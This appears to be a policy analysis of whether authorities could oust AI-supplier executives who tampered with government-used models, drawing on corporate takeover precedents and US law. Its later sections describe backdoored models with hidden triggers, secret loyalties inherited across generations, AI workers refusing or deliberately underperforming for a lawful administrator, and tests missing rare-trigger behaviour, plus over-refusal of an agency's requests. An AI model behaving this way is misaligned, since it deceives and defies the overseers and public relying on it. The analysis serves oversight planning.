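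The company's ownership changed much less. Investors still own it, although a trust for fire victims received more than a fifth of the shares. Courthouse News reports that California's utilities regulator approved PG&E's $57.6bn plan for leaving bankruptcy on condition that half its directors live in the state. The regulator also gained the power to revoke PG&E's operating licence if the company caused another catastrophic fire or failed to become safer. A state law passed that June would let a new non-profit company, Golden State Energy, take over if the licence were revoked. Without such a successor, few people would believe the regulator would ever revoke it.

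PG&E's new leaders did not quickly make its power lines safer. By November 2020, the regulator had found notably more defects in PG&E's management of trees and other vegetation than at other utilities (Utility Dive, 2020). The next April, the regulator put the company into the first of six stages of closer oversight, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *PG&E Bankruptcy*. Replacing a few leaders was far easier than repairing thousands of miles of neglected equipment. Tampering hidden in an AI supplier's models could likewise outlast the executives who ordered it.

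### Germany's trusteeship over Gazprom Germania

Germany took control of the gas company Gazprom Germania within days in spring 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. At the end of March, its owner, the Russian state gas company Gazprom, announced that it had given the subsidiary up. The German government found that an obscure Russian firm was acquiring it and had ordered its liquidation. Gazprom Germania's businesses sold gas to local utilities and factories, helped run pipelines and operated the country's largest gas store, at Rehden, which was almost empty.

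On 4 April, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, appointed Germany's energy regulator as trustee. The owner keeps the shares, but the trustee casts their votes and can dismiss and appoint managers. Habeck relied on foreign-trade law, which required a buyer from outside the European Union to get approval before acquiring critical infrastructure. The buyer had no approval, so Habeck did not have to prove that anyone in Moscow had left the gas store empty on purpose.

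The trustee put an experienced energy manager, Egbert Laege, in charge, and the staff kept trading gas. But Russia still controlled much of the supply. On 11 May, it imposed sanctions on Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, which stopped Russian deliveries to them. Habeck estimated the loss at 10 million cubic metres a day, about 3% of Germany's gas imports from Russia. The company had to buy replacement gas at very high prices. The German government lent it billions of euros, renamed it Securing Energy for Europe and nationalised it in November. A month later, the European Commission approved €6.3bn of new public capital.

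Removing Gazprom did not cause all of these losses. Russia also cut deliveries to other German companies that summer, and gas prices would have soared no matter who ran this company. Households and factories kept receiving gas throughout. If the government had done nothing, the liquidation might have caused more disruption than the trusteeship did.

### Special administration in Britain

Britain has a legal procedure, called special administration, designed for this kind of problem. A court appoints an administrator who must keep an essential service running while restructuring the company or finding a buyer, whereas an administrator in an ordinary insolvency works mainly for the company's creditors.

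Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, was the first company to enter the energy version of the procedure, according to the UK Parliament's record of a committee hearing. It ran out of money in November 2021, when wholesale gas prices were very high. Its customers kept their supply, and its sale to a rival, Octopus, was completed in December 2022, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Octopus promised no redundancies at Bulb, as reported in Credit Strategy's *Spending watchdog reportedly to investigate Octopus's Bulb deal*.

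Bulb's co-founder, Hayden Wood, stayed on as chief executive for about eight months after administrators took control of the company, answering to them on a salary of £250,000. A government could likewise keep one of the five executives on, without control, if it briefly needed his knowledge, though it would have to watch him closely.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* put the cost to taxpayers at £3.02bn by January 2023, or about £2,000 per customer. Much of the money bought energy, and the government expected to recover most of it from Octopus. The government later said it would not get everything back and intended to charge energy consumers for the shortfall. A minister's parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, estimates the net cost at £240m, or about £160 per Bulb customer.

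Bulb's case shows that special administration can keep a service running under new control. But Bulb had run out of money, and nobody had caught its managers breaking the law, so Thames Water is a better test of whether a government will use the procedure against a company it has good reason to distrust.

Thames Water has about 16 million customers and debts of around £20bn, and it is notorious for leaks and sewage pollution. MPs expect it to incur more than £900m in penalties over five years, according to the EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026). In February 2026, a minister called special administration a well-established way to keep the company operating, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thames Water* (2026). The company's pipes and treatment works are standard technology, and most of its more than 9,000 employees would presumably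 stay under an administrator. But at the start of December, the company was still not in special administration.

The committee puts much of the blame on the law. A court can appoint a special administrator if a water company fails to carry out its basic functions, but the rules are so vague that the government would risk a long legal fight if it relied on poor performance alone. Insolvency is the only dependable ground, and Thames Water's lenders keep postponing it. They recently agreed to provide another £2.4bn, enough to last the company until next autumn, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. Under their proposed rescue, they would write off £6.4bn of debt, and the authorities would waive some penalties for a time.

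Special administration would also cost the government money immediately, which gives the lenders some bargaining power. In late November, Thames Water warned the High Court that special administration was the most likely result if judges blocked a plan to delay its debt repayments, as Parke reports in *Thames Water warns High Court it will 'most likely' plunge into administration*. The company was using a procedure that exists to protect customers as an argument for delaying those repayments.

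Thames Water's shareholders have lost control of the company. They withdrew around 2024 and the lenders now own it in practice, so the argument is over who should replace the shareholders. In September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for laws to make it easier to bring failing water companies into public ownership.

A similar law for AI suppliers would need a trigger other than insolvency. Otherwise, if the five executives' company were profitable, the law would give a court no grounds to appoint an administrator, however strong the evidence of tampering.

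### Fujitsu and the Horizon scandal

More than 11,000 British Post Office branches use Horizon, an accounting system that the Japanese company Fujitsu supplies and runs. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's records. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. In December 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, apologised to MPs in January 2024 and accepted a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. The company also promised not to bid for most new government work during the public inquiry.

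Fujitsu kept running Horizon anyway. In late 2025, the Post Office extended the contract to March 2027 for about £41m. It had already tried to reduce its dependence on Fujitsu by moving Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, but gave up in 2022 after spending about £31m. Horizon's planned replacement also fell years behind schedule. In 2025, the Post Office began looking for another company to run Horizon in the meantime.

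Replacing Fujitsu took so long mainly because Horizon was more than 20 years old and written for one customer, so few people outside Fujitsu understood it well enough to take over. The Post Office also couldn't close thousands of branches while a new supplier learned the system. Foreign ownership does not explain the delay, because the data centres and many of the engineers who knew the system were in the United Kingdom, within reach of British courts.

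The delays show how hard it can be to replace an old, custom-built system. The benefits agency might have similar difficulty if it used the five executives' models for 20 years, even if it had always had the right to leave. But the Horizon case doesn't show that the Post Office needed Fujitsu's managers, because the government never tried to put someone else in charge of Fujitsu's British business while the same engineers looked after Horizon.

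### The review of SpaceX's contracts

In June 2025, President Trump and Elon Musk quarrelled publicly. Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk briefly threatened to withdraw SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's rival capsule had carried its first crew the year before, but NASA did not trust it to bring them home, so it returned empty.

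The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which ones it could end. Officials concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon or NASA. In October, the US Space Force awarded SpaceX $714m for five of the seven launches it assigned for the year.

Eight months after his quarrel with Musk, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's models. SpaceX had kept its contracts, probably in part because it was harder to replace. The Pentagon could choose between several good AI models, but no other American company could launch as often as SpaceX or had a capsule that NASA trusted with astronauts. However, Trump and Musk were on better terms by autumn, so SpaceX might have kept its contracts even if its competitors had been stronger.

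Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth later considered using against Anthropic. This was meant to keep the rockets without Musk. The government could have reached SpaceX's workers and launch sites because they were mostly in the United States. But the administration did not seize the company, so nobody found out how well it would have worked under other people.

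### Nexperia and its Chinese factories

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and ships more than 110 billion products a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025). The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

By September 2025, Dutch officials believed that Zhang was improperly moving money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. On 30 September, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952 (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order let him block or reverse company decisions while production continued (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

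A Dutch court acted separately a week later, after members of Nexperia's board asked it to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. This was in effect another form of trusteeship, in which Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer use them to outvote anyone. Nexperia's chief financial officer, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive and ran the company with other senior managers who already worked there.

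The court therefore removed Zhang from the European business quickly, but it could not enforce its decision in China. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, in Europe. It used to send most of them to China for packaging, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. In October, China temporarily blocked exports of the finished chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked urgently for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

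Nexperia's Chinese managers also stopped obeying headquarters. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorised bank accounts and taking the official seals that Chinese companies use to approve documents. Headquarters halted wafer shipments to the Chinese factory, citing the unpaid bills. The Chinese side blamed the halt for its difficulty delivering chips.

After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the end of October, China began to allow exports again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He called the suspension a constructive step and said that China had shown goodwill by acting to restore chip supplies. Zhang still did not get his job back. Wingtech acknowledged that the court's measures still kept it from full control, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*.

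In the BAE case, one official's decision was enough to end the investigation. In the Netherlands, two separate authorities had acted, so the minister could make a concession to China but could not reverse the court's decision. Karremans may also have found his order easier to give up because the court had already removed Zhang.

In February 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal kept Zhang suspended and ordered a full investigation. Its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* also acknowledges that a rift between the Chinese and other divisions had developed after the court's first measures, and that Nexperia's production chain was "severely disrupted".

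Nexperia's two halves have since moved further apart. The court-appointed officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for the lost supply. The Chinese factories have been testing wafers from local suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). A Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029.

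Courts in the two countries have also issued conflicting orders. In early November 2026, a Chinese court barred Nexperia and others from selling its shares or certain patents and other assets, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper. On 11 November, the Amsterdam court prohibited Wingtech from using that ruling to obstruct Nexperia's business and set fines of up to €300m. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the Dutch decision has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

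The dispute has also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech says the court-appointed officials proposed a split in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide Nexperia, but they are asking investors about buying a stake. A split would largely formalise the current situation, in which Wingtech has kept the part of the business that Dutch courts could not reach.

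### How well does the expected pattern hold?

The seven cases only partly fit two reasonable expectations. The first is that governments can easily remove the people in charge if the technology is standard, the staff stay and the law provides for an administrator. The second is that removal is harder if essential knowledge or supplies are outside the government's reach.

Bulb fits the pattern well, and PG&E replaced its leaders easily even without an administrator. Thames Water has the same practical advantages as Bulb but has avoided special administration for years. Gazprom Germania and Nexperia also break the pattern, because the authorities took control from their owners very quickly even though both companies relied heavily on a foreign country. Russia and China could not prevent the takeovers but could retaliate afterwards.

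The cases make more sense when grouped by what the authorities tried to replace. Authorities usually succeeded when they removed owners or managers from control and kept the organisation running. Fujitsu and SpaceX, whose customers instead looked for ways to stop using them, kept their positions. An embedded supplier may therefore be very hard to replace while its controlling group is fairly easy to remove, at least if the staff, equipment and supplies are within the government's reach.

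Seven cases are too few to establish this, and the owners who lost control may instead have lost it because they lacked the protection of wealth and political influence. Bulb had run out of money, and Gazprom and Wingtech were foreign companies with few political friends in Germany or the Netherlands. The five executives are wealthy citizens of the country whose politics they have been influencing.

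The standard of proof also affected how quickly authorities could act. Habeck needed only an unapproved purchase to act, and the Dutch court suspended Zhang four months before ordering a full investigation of Nexperia. If the invented country's law allowed it, a court could suspend the five executives on strong preliminary evidence and investigate fully afterwards. But a hostile government could misuse this power against an innocent supplier, and Wingtech argues that it has suffered such discrimination.

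In early December 2026, the cases stood as follows.

| Case | What came to light | Who depended on it | Did the controllers lose control? | What the service suffered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PG&E | Neglected lines caused a deadly fire | About 16 million Californians | Leaders left; investors kept the company | No interruption from the changes |
| Gazprom Germania | Unapproved transfer and liquidation order | Gas users across Germany | Yes, within days | Lost Russian gas and needed billions in public money |
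| Bulb | Insolvency, with no crime alleged | 1.5 million customers | Yes | Supply continued; net cost about £240m |
| Thames Water | Pollution, leaks and heavy debt | About 16 million customers | Shareholders left; lenders took their place | Water still flows, but poor performance continues |
| Fujitsu (Horizon) | Faulty software behind wrongful convictions | More than 11,000 post office branches | No | Horizon kept running; its replacement is years late |
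| SpaceX | Nothing; a political quarrel | NASA and the Pentagon | No | No interruption |
| Nexperia | Alleged transfers of assets and technology abroad | Carmakers and electronics firms | Yes in Europe, no in China | Chip shortages and a divided company |

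## Could the authorities run the AI without the people who built it?

When Germany put a trustee in charge of Gazprom Germania, the staff knew how to trade gas and kept doing it. An administrator who took over the five executives' company would inherit a much less familiar business, and would have to keep the models used for payments, benefits and the army running with only the staff who stayed.

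To keep today's models running, the authorities would mostly need to preserve what already works. But they would have to train new models to keep up with other companies, and only a few organisations in the world do that well.

### What a court could hand over

| Part | What an order or seizure secures | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Copies of the files | Which version customers actually use, and the keys that decrypt it |
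| Servers | The machines, or an order to their owner to keep them on | People who can repair them |
| Serving software | The source code | Knowing how to run it under heavy load |
| Credentials | Keys and accounts in the company's records | Keys that the executives memorised or hid |
| Staff | Testimony, and a ban on destroying records | Willing work |
| Ability to train a successor | Data, code and records of past experiments | The judgement to decide what to try next |

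**Weights.** A supplier may keep hundreds of saved versions of a model, including some customised for particular clients. Engineers can compute a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and check whether the administrator's copy matches the one answering the benefits agency's requests. If the hashes match, she has the right model, though it may still be unsafe to trust.

Police often seize computers as evidence. Seizing the servers that run an indispensable AI system would cause the outage that officials fear, so investigators would have to copy the logs and leave the machines running.

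**Serving software** splits a large model across several chips, because it does not fit on one, and groups customers' requests so that the chips can process many at once. Free programs do this for open-weight models, but a supplier usually tunes its own software to its own models. Suppose the administrator's improvised version handles only a fifth as many requests per chip as the company's. If payments, benefits and army logistics normally use 10% of the company's chips, they would now need 50%. She could still serve them by cutting off less urgent customers.

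**Credentials.** Customers' software uses certificates to confirm that it has reached the right server. Since March 2026, new public web certificates have lasted at most 200 days, and the administrator can renew them only if she controls the company's web addresses. She also needs the company's signing keys, because customers' machines may reject an update without the right signature. A judge can order the company to hand over the keys it has on file, but American courts disagree about whether they can force a defendant to reveal a memorised password.

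Running a service takes fewer people than building it. If the service needed eight specialists on duty at all times, the administrator would need about 34 in total, each working 40 hours a week. In a company with 400 engineers, the administrator could lose 90% of them and still cover every shift, provided that enough of these specialists stayed.

### Why seizing an AI laboratory might fail

Training a successor is much harder to secure by court order. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* makes the most detailed case that a takeover would fail. The essay, prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is by jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most advanced models.

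The essay argues that a frontier lab, unlike a steel mill, has no known recipe to follow. Researchers bet on experiments whose results they can't always explain, and they leave much of what they learn unwritten. A handful of them can determine whether a lab leads or falls behind. In California they can leave for a rival at any time, and many are already too rich for a bonus to keep them.

The essay imagines the government coercing a lab one demand at a time. The Pentagon first gets an existing model on its own terms, but within three months competitors have better ones. It then demands the lab's newest model and finds that the lab has trained it to refuse some military work. After a legal fight, the lab has to retrain it. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key researchers resign within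 a month. Investors become alarmed, the government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats, and more people leave. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This scenario is invented, but some evidence supports the reasoning behind it. Money and chips evidently do not guarantee a leading model. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the leading American labs when the essay appeared. Leicht writes in *The Moonshot* that Elon Musk's company xAI now rents out computing power to Anthropic.

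The essay also discusses replacing a lab's chief executive, its closest example to removing a controlling group. According to the essay, this would probably work better on paper than in practice, because a government "can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week".

### How much a frozen model would lose

The essay calls a seized model a "depreciating asset". Schneier (2026) agrees in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models lose their value within months, once newer ones appear.

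But this is mainly a loss relative to rivals. A model that decides benefit claims correctly in March will decide the same claims just as well in September. When the benefit rules change, the agency can often adapt the model by rewriting its prompts, without changing the weights.

Failing to improve the AI is more dangerous if the work is a contest against someone else. Payment checks get weaker as fraudsters adopt better AI, and an army could lose out to an enemy with newer models. jhallard accepts that older models are good enough for some military uses, but not for cyberwarfare or scenario planning.

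The administrator also needs the frozen model only until another supplier takes over, which took at most 120 days in the earlier example. Rapid depreciation weakens the executives' position too, because they would have less to threaten the country with once open-weight models caught up with the frozen one.

Other companies also employ people with the skills she needs. Researchers can move freely between labs, as the essay itself stresses. More people, including staff at cloud companies, know how to run a large model than how to invent one. But borrowed engineers would need time to learn unfamiliar code, and those from a rival might care more about winning the benefits contract for their own employer.

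In the essay, researchers slow down and resign because the government is forcing them to build something they think is wrong. But if exposure shows engineers that their bosses used the models to keep spare parts from certain army units, they may well want to help undo the damage.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The best-known test of staff loyalty at an AI company is less encouraging for the administrator. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal authority to do this, but it had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn to OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

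Within three days of Altman's dismissal, most employees had signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

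The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered Altman a new research team and, according to the letter, had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Without this offer, the staff would have had to find new employers with enough chips for similar work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. So OpenAI's models could probably have kept running without Altman, even though its board could not keep the staff without him.

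If the same share of the administrator's 400 engineers left, she would have fewer than 40. That would be barely enough for the rota, and only if they happened to have the right skills.

However, OpenAI's staff had little reason to accept the dismissal. The board published no evidence of wrongdoing, and a law firm's review later found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The crisis also threatened a planned deal, valuing OpenAI at about $86bn, in which many employees hoped to sell shares.

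The five executives would be under arrest, with an auditor's report and logs as evidence against them, so they could hardly lead their staff to a new employer. But some engineers might not believe the evidence, and others might be afraid to cooperate because they had helped with the tampering, perhaps unknowingly. Prosecutors might have to offer some of them immunity, and the administrator could pay others to stay, as AIG did with its traders.

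OpenAI's staff never had to carry out their threat. During the next year, Sutskever, the technology chief Mira Murati and several other senior people left anyway, and OpenAI kept releasing leading models. This is evidence that a lab can lose a few central people without falling behind, although a company can absorb gradual departures more easily than a walkout.

### What American law allows

Many of the leading AI companies are American, so US law is a useful example. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. The government doesn't have to own the company to remove its executives and keep the service running. The main legal powers are better suited to one of these two tasks than the other.

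| Power | Could it remove the executives? | Could it keep the models running? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | No | Probably, if the government asks for the existing service |
| Emergency economic powers | No, but it could freeze some of their assets | No, but it could help stop assets leaving the country |
| Compulsory purchase | Yes, if the government buys control | Yes, with authority from Congress and fair payment |
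| Criminal seizure | Yes, through arrests and court orders | Only if someone else takes over the company |

**The Defense Production Act** dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that its best-established power lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Other powers go further, letting the president allocate a company's services on conditions the government sets, or require the company to accept a contract. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

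Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand something that a company does not already sell. Some federal agencies think it can, but the regulations normally let a company reject such an order, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would find it harder to make Anthropic retrain Claude than to make it supply the existing model without its contractual limits. Forced retraining could also violate the company's freedom of speech if courts treat training decisions as editorial choices. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and chose the supply-chain designation instead.

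The Act suits the invented case better than it suited Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic, because the benefits agency wants the same service on the same terms. Ordering that is much easier to justify than ordering a new product. An order would bind the company no matter who was running it, so it would be a good response to a threat to withdraw the service. Refusing can be a crime, and Rozenshtein expects a company would probably comply under protest while asking a judge to suspend the order. But if the government ordered the company to train the tampering out of its models, the company could argue that this was a new product.

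These powers are also politically disputed. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. The Act also has non-coercive uses. During the Iran war, Trump invoked it to let munitions companies make voluntary agreements with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

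The Act could also lapse when the government needs it. Congress has to renew it periodically, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include the powers to compel a company among the few provisions it lists as permanent. A stopgap law moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed it on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

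**Emergency economic powers** under a law known as IEEPA let the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes this condition as usually read broadly, but it would still be a poor fit for five citizens tampering with benefit claims at home. The law would be more useful if they had foreign partners or tried to move the business overseas.

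Redwood Research adds that taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, which the president could forbid. A ban would make it harder for the executives to keep part of the business beyond the courts' reach, as Wingtech did with Nexperia's Chinese factories. But freezing a company's money could make it harder to pay for electricity, so officials would need to exempt operating costs.

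**Compulsory purchase** lets the government take property for public use if it pays fair compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can count as property, so this could cover unpublished weights as well as buildings. But the president needs a law that authorises the purchase. In 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. The seizure had left the managers in place, because the government had asked the steel companies' presidents to run the mills on its behalf.

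Another problem is that the five executives might receive billions in compensation for their shares. Schneier suggests turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets, when they would presumably be cheap. But a company that a whole country depends on could be worth a great deal, although news of the tampering would lower its price.

**Criminal seizure** deals with the executives most directly. Police can arrest them, and a judge can bar them from the company's systems as a condition of bail. Investigators can use warrants to copy weights and logs. Under racketeering law, a court can also order people to give up their stake in an organisation and limit what they do afterwards.

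Prosecutors used this law against the Teamsters, a large American union with links to organised crime. Under a 1989 settlement, court-appointed officers investigated corrupt officials and forced many of them out while the union went on representing its members. The supervision lasted more than 25 years. A case against the executives would need proof of a pattern of crimes, so it might come too late to help with Friday's benefit payments.

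A government could combine these powers by arresting the executives, asking a court to appoint an administrator and ordering the company to keep supplying essential customers. It might also rewrite any law that got in its way, as jhallard assumes a sufficiently determined government would, but the executives could use the time this took to hide keys or drive away the engineers who testified.

### What if AI systems replace the staff?

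An administrator can keep the models running only if someone besides the executives understands them. AI companies are trying to automate much of the work on these models, including the research.

jhallard thinks automation could eventually make a lab easier to control. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. One that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and governments have long experience of handling those. They can replace executives or hold them personally liable. A patient government could simply wait until the researchers' threat to leave no longer mattered.

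Forethought draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same trend. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but leaders could make AI workers loyal only to them. In one of its scenarios, a company's managers reject ethical limits on an AI that works as an engineer because the limits would reduce productivity. The AI then follows any legal instruction, including one to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation can pass the loyalty on to the next.

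Which of them is right depends largely on whom the AI workers obey after the arrests. If they work for whoever lawfully runs the company, the administrator may be better off than with human engineers, because she would have a complete workforce that knew the code and could not leave for another company.

If the AI workers are loyal to the executives, she may have nobody to run the systems. The AI workers could refuse her instructions, or pretend to help while deliberately doing the work badly. A company with 15 human employees could not fill a rota of 34, and its rivals might have few engineers to lend if they had automated too. She could ask a rival's AI models to study the code, but she would have to trust the rival. The arrests might never happen, because there might be no human engineers left to testify.

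As jhallard acknowledges, nobody knows whether AI can replace the researchers whose judgement matters most. But the executives could become harder to remove well before it could, because they would only need to automate the few dozen jobs that keep the service running. Outsiders might not notice when the last person who could restart the payments model left. A government would therefore take a risk by waiting for automation to weaken the researchers, because the executives could spend those years making the AI workers loyal to themselves.

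## Could the group sabotage the systems it supplies?

Even an administrator who has the weights, the servers and enough engineers could be running software that the five executives can interfere with. The executives' ability to do so depends on which systems they can still reach and what they did to the models before their arrest.

### Four kinds of harm

The simplest way to do harm is to cut off access. The company stops answering requests or ends a licence, and customers notice at once. The model is undamaged, so service can resume as soon as someone reverses the decision.

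Withholding updates works more slowly. It leaves customers with a frozen model, and nobody corrects newly discovered faults or closes security holes.

In both cases, the group withdraws something it used to provide. The other two kinds are sabotage, because the system keeps running but does the wrong thing. The group could use an update to change a model's behaviour, for example by making the payments model hold back transfers it used to release. But the group needs a way to deliver the update, and the customer may be able to refuse it.

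Hidden behaviour is already in a model's weights when the customer receives them. It stays dormant until the model meets a particular condition, often called a trigger. A secret loyalty is broader than a single trigger with a single effect, because it may lead the model to favour the same person or group in many situations. Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. If the payments, benefits and army models all came from one original, they could share the same flaw, and officials could learn little by using one to check another.

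| Kind of harm | Supplier's own servers | Customer's cloud | Isolated network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting off access | Yes, immediately | Only through the licence or the cloud company | No |
| Withholding updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing behaviour through an update | Yes, possibly without telling anyone | Only if the customer or cloud company installs it | Only if the customer brings it in and installs it |
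| Hidden behaviour already in the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the group cannot easily send it a signal |

An administrator who takes over the supplier's servers and cancels the executives' credentials blocks most of the sabotage methods in the first column. These steps don't remove hidden behaviour, because it is built into the model weights she has taken over.

The possible damage also depends on what each system is allowed to do. If an officer must approve every fuel delivery, a disloyal model can give bad advice but cannot strand a tank column on its own. A payments model that releases billions of dollars without human approval could do much more harm before anyone noticed.

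### Did Anthropic have a remote switch?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to an unusually detailed public argument about what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with the company for the Pentagon, wrote a memo on 2 March 2026 to justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

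According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nothing in the government's records explained how Anthropic could do this. Michael repeated the claim in a sworn declaration on 17 March, calling it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and instead described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version before delivering it.

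Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a sworn declaration that the company's part in putting Claude on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model. After that, he said, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what Pentagon staff ask it. The model is static, so it cannot change or degrade by itself. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use.

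Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington much the same in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company said in its filing that it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the filing specifically addressed classified military networks.

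Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. But the Pentagon ran the systems and could have produced evidence of a remote connection if it had found one. It offered none, and its lawyers did not claim that the Pentagon had found any wrongdoing when it audited the Anthropic technology it already had.

### What Anthropic's statements leave open

The statements apply to a particular arrangement, not to everything Anthropic sells. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that watch for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a monitor that only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model. Anthropic therefore apparently lacks the live control over Claude Gov that it has over the commercial version. That control can extend to shutting a commercial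 model off completely, as when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer in June.

Anthropic's lack of access also would not prevent it from putting something harmful in the next version. The court noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so officials who distrust one can keep the old one. They would then go without improvements, just as they would if the supplier withheld updates.

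A static model cannot acquire a secret loyalty after delivery, but it can keep one it already had. The supplier would not need a remote switch to activate that loyalty, because the model would respond to something it encountered in its ordinary work.

Testing before deployment is supposed to catch sabotage. The Pentagon and its cloud providers give each model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with those of other models and people. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced. That lack of evidence was a good reason to rule against the government, but it does not show that the tests would work. Tests built from typical tasks are good at finding typical mistakes, but they could easily miss behaviour that someone had designed to appear only in rare circumstances.

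A model can also fail a government without anyone intending it. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and nothing in the court's records suggests that the agency suspected malice. If the five executives' models refused to decide certain benefit claims, the agency using them might struggle to tell sabotage from an overly strict safeguard.

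### What the courts made of the risk

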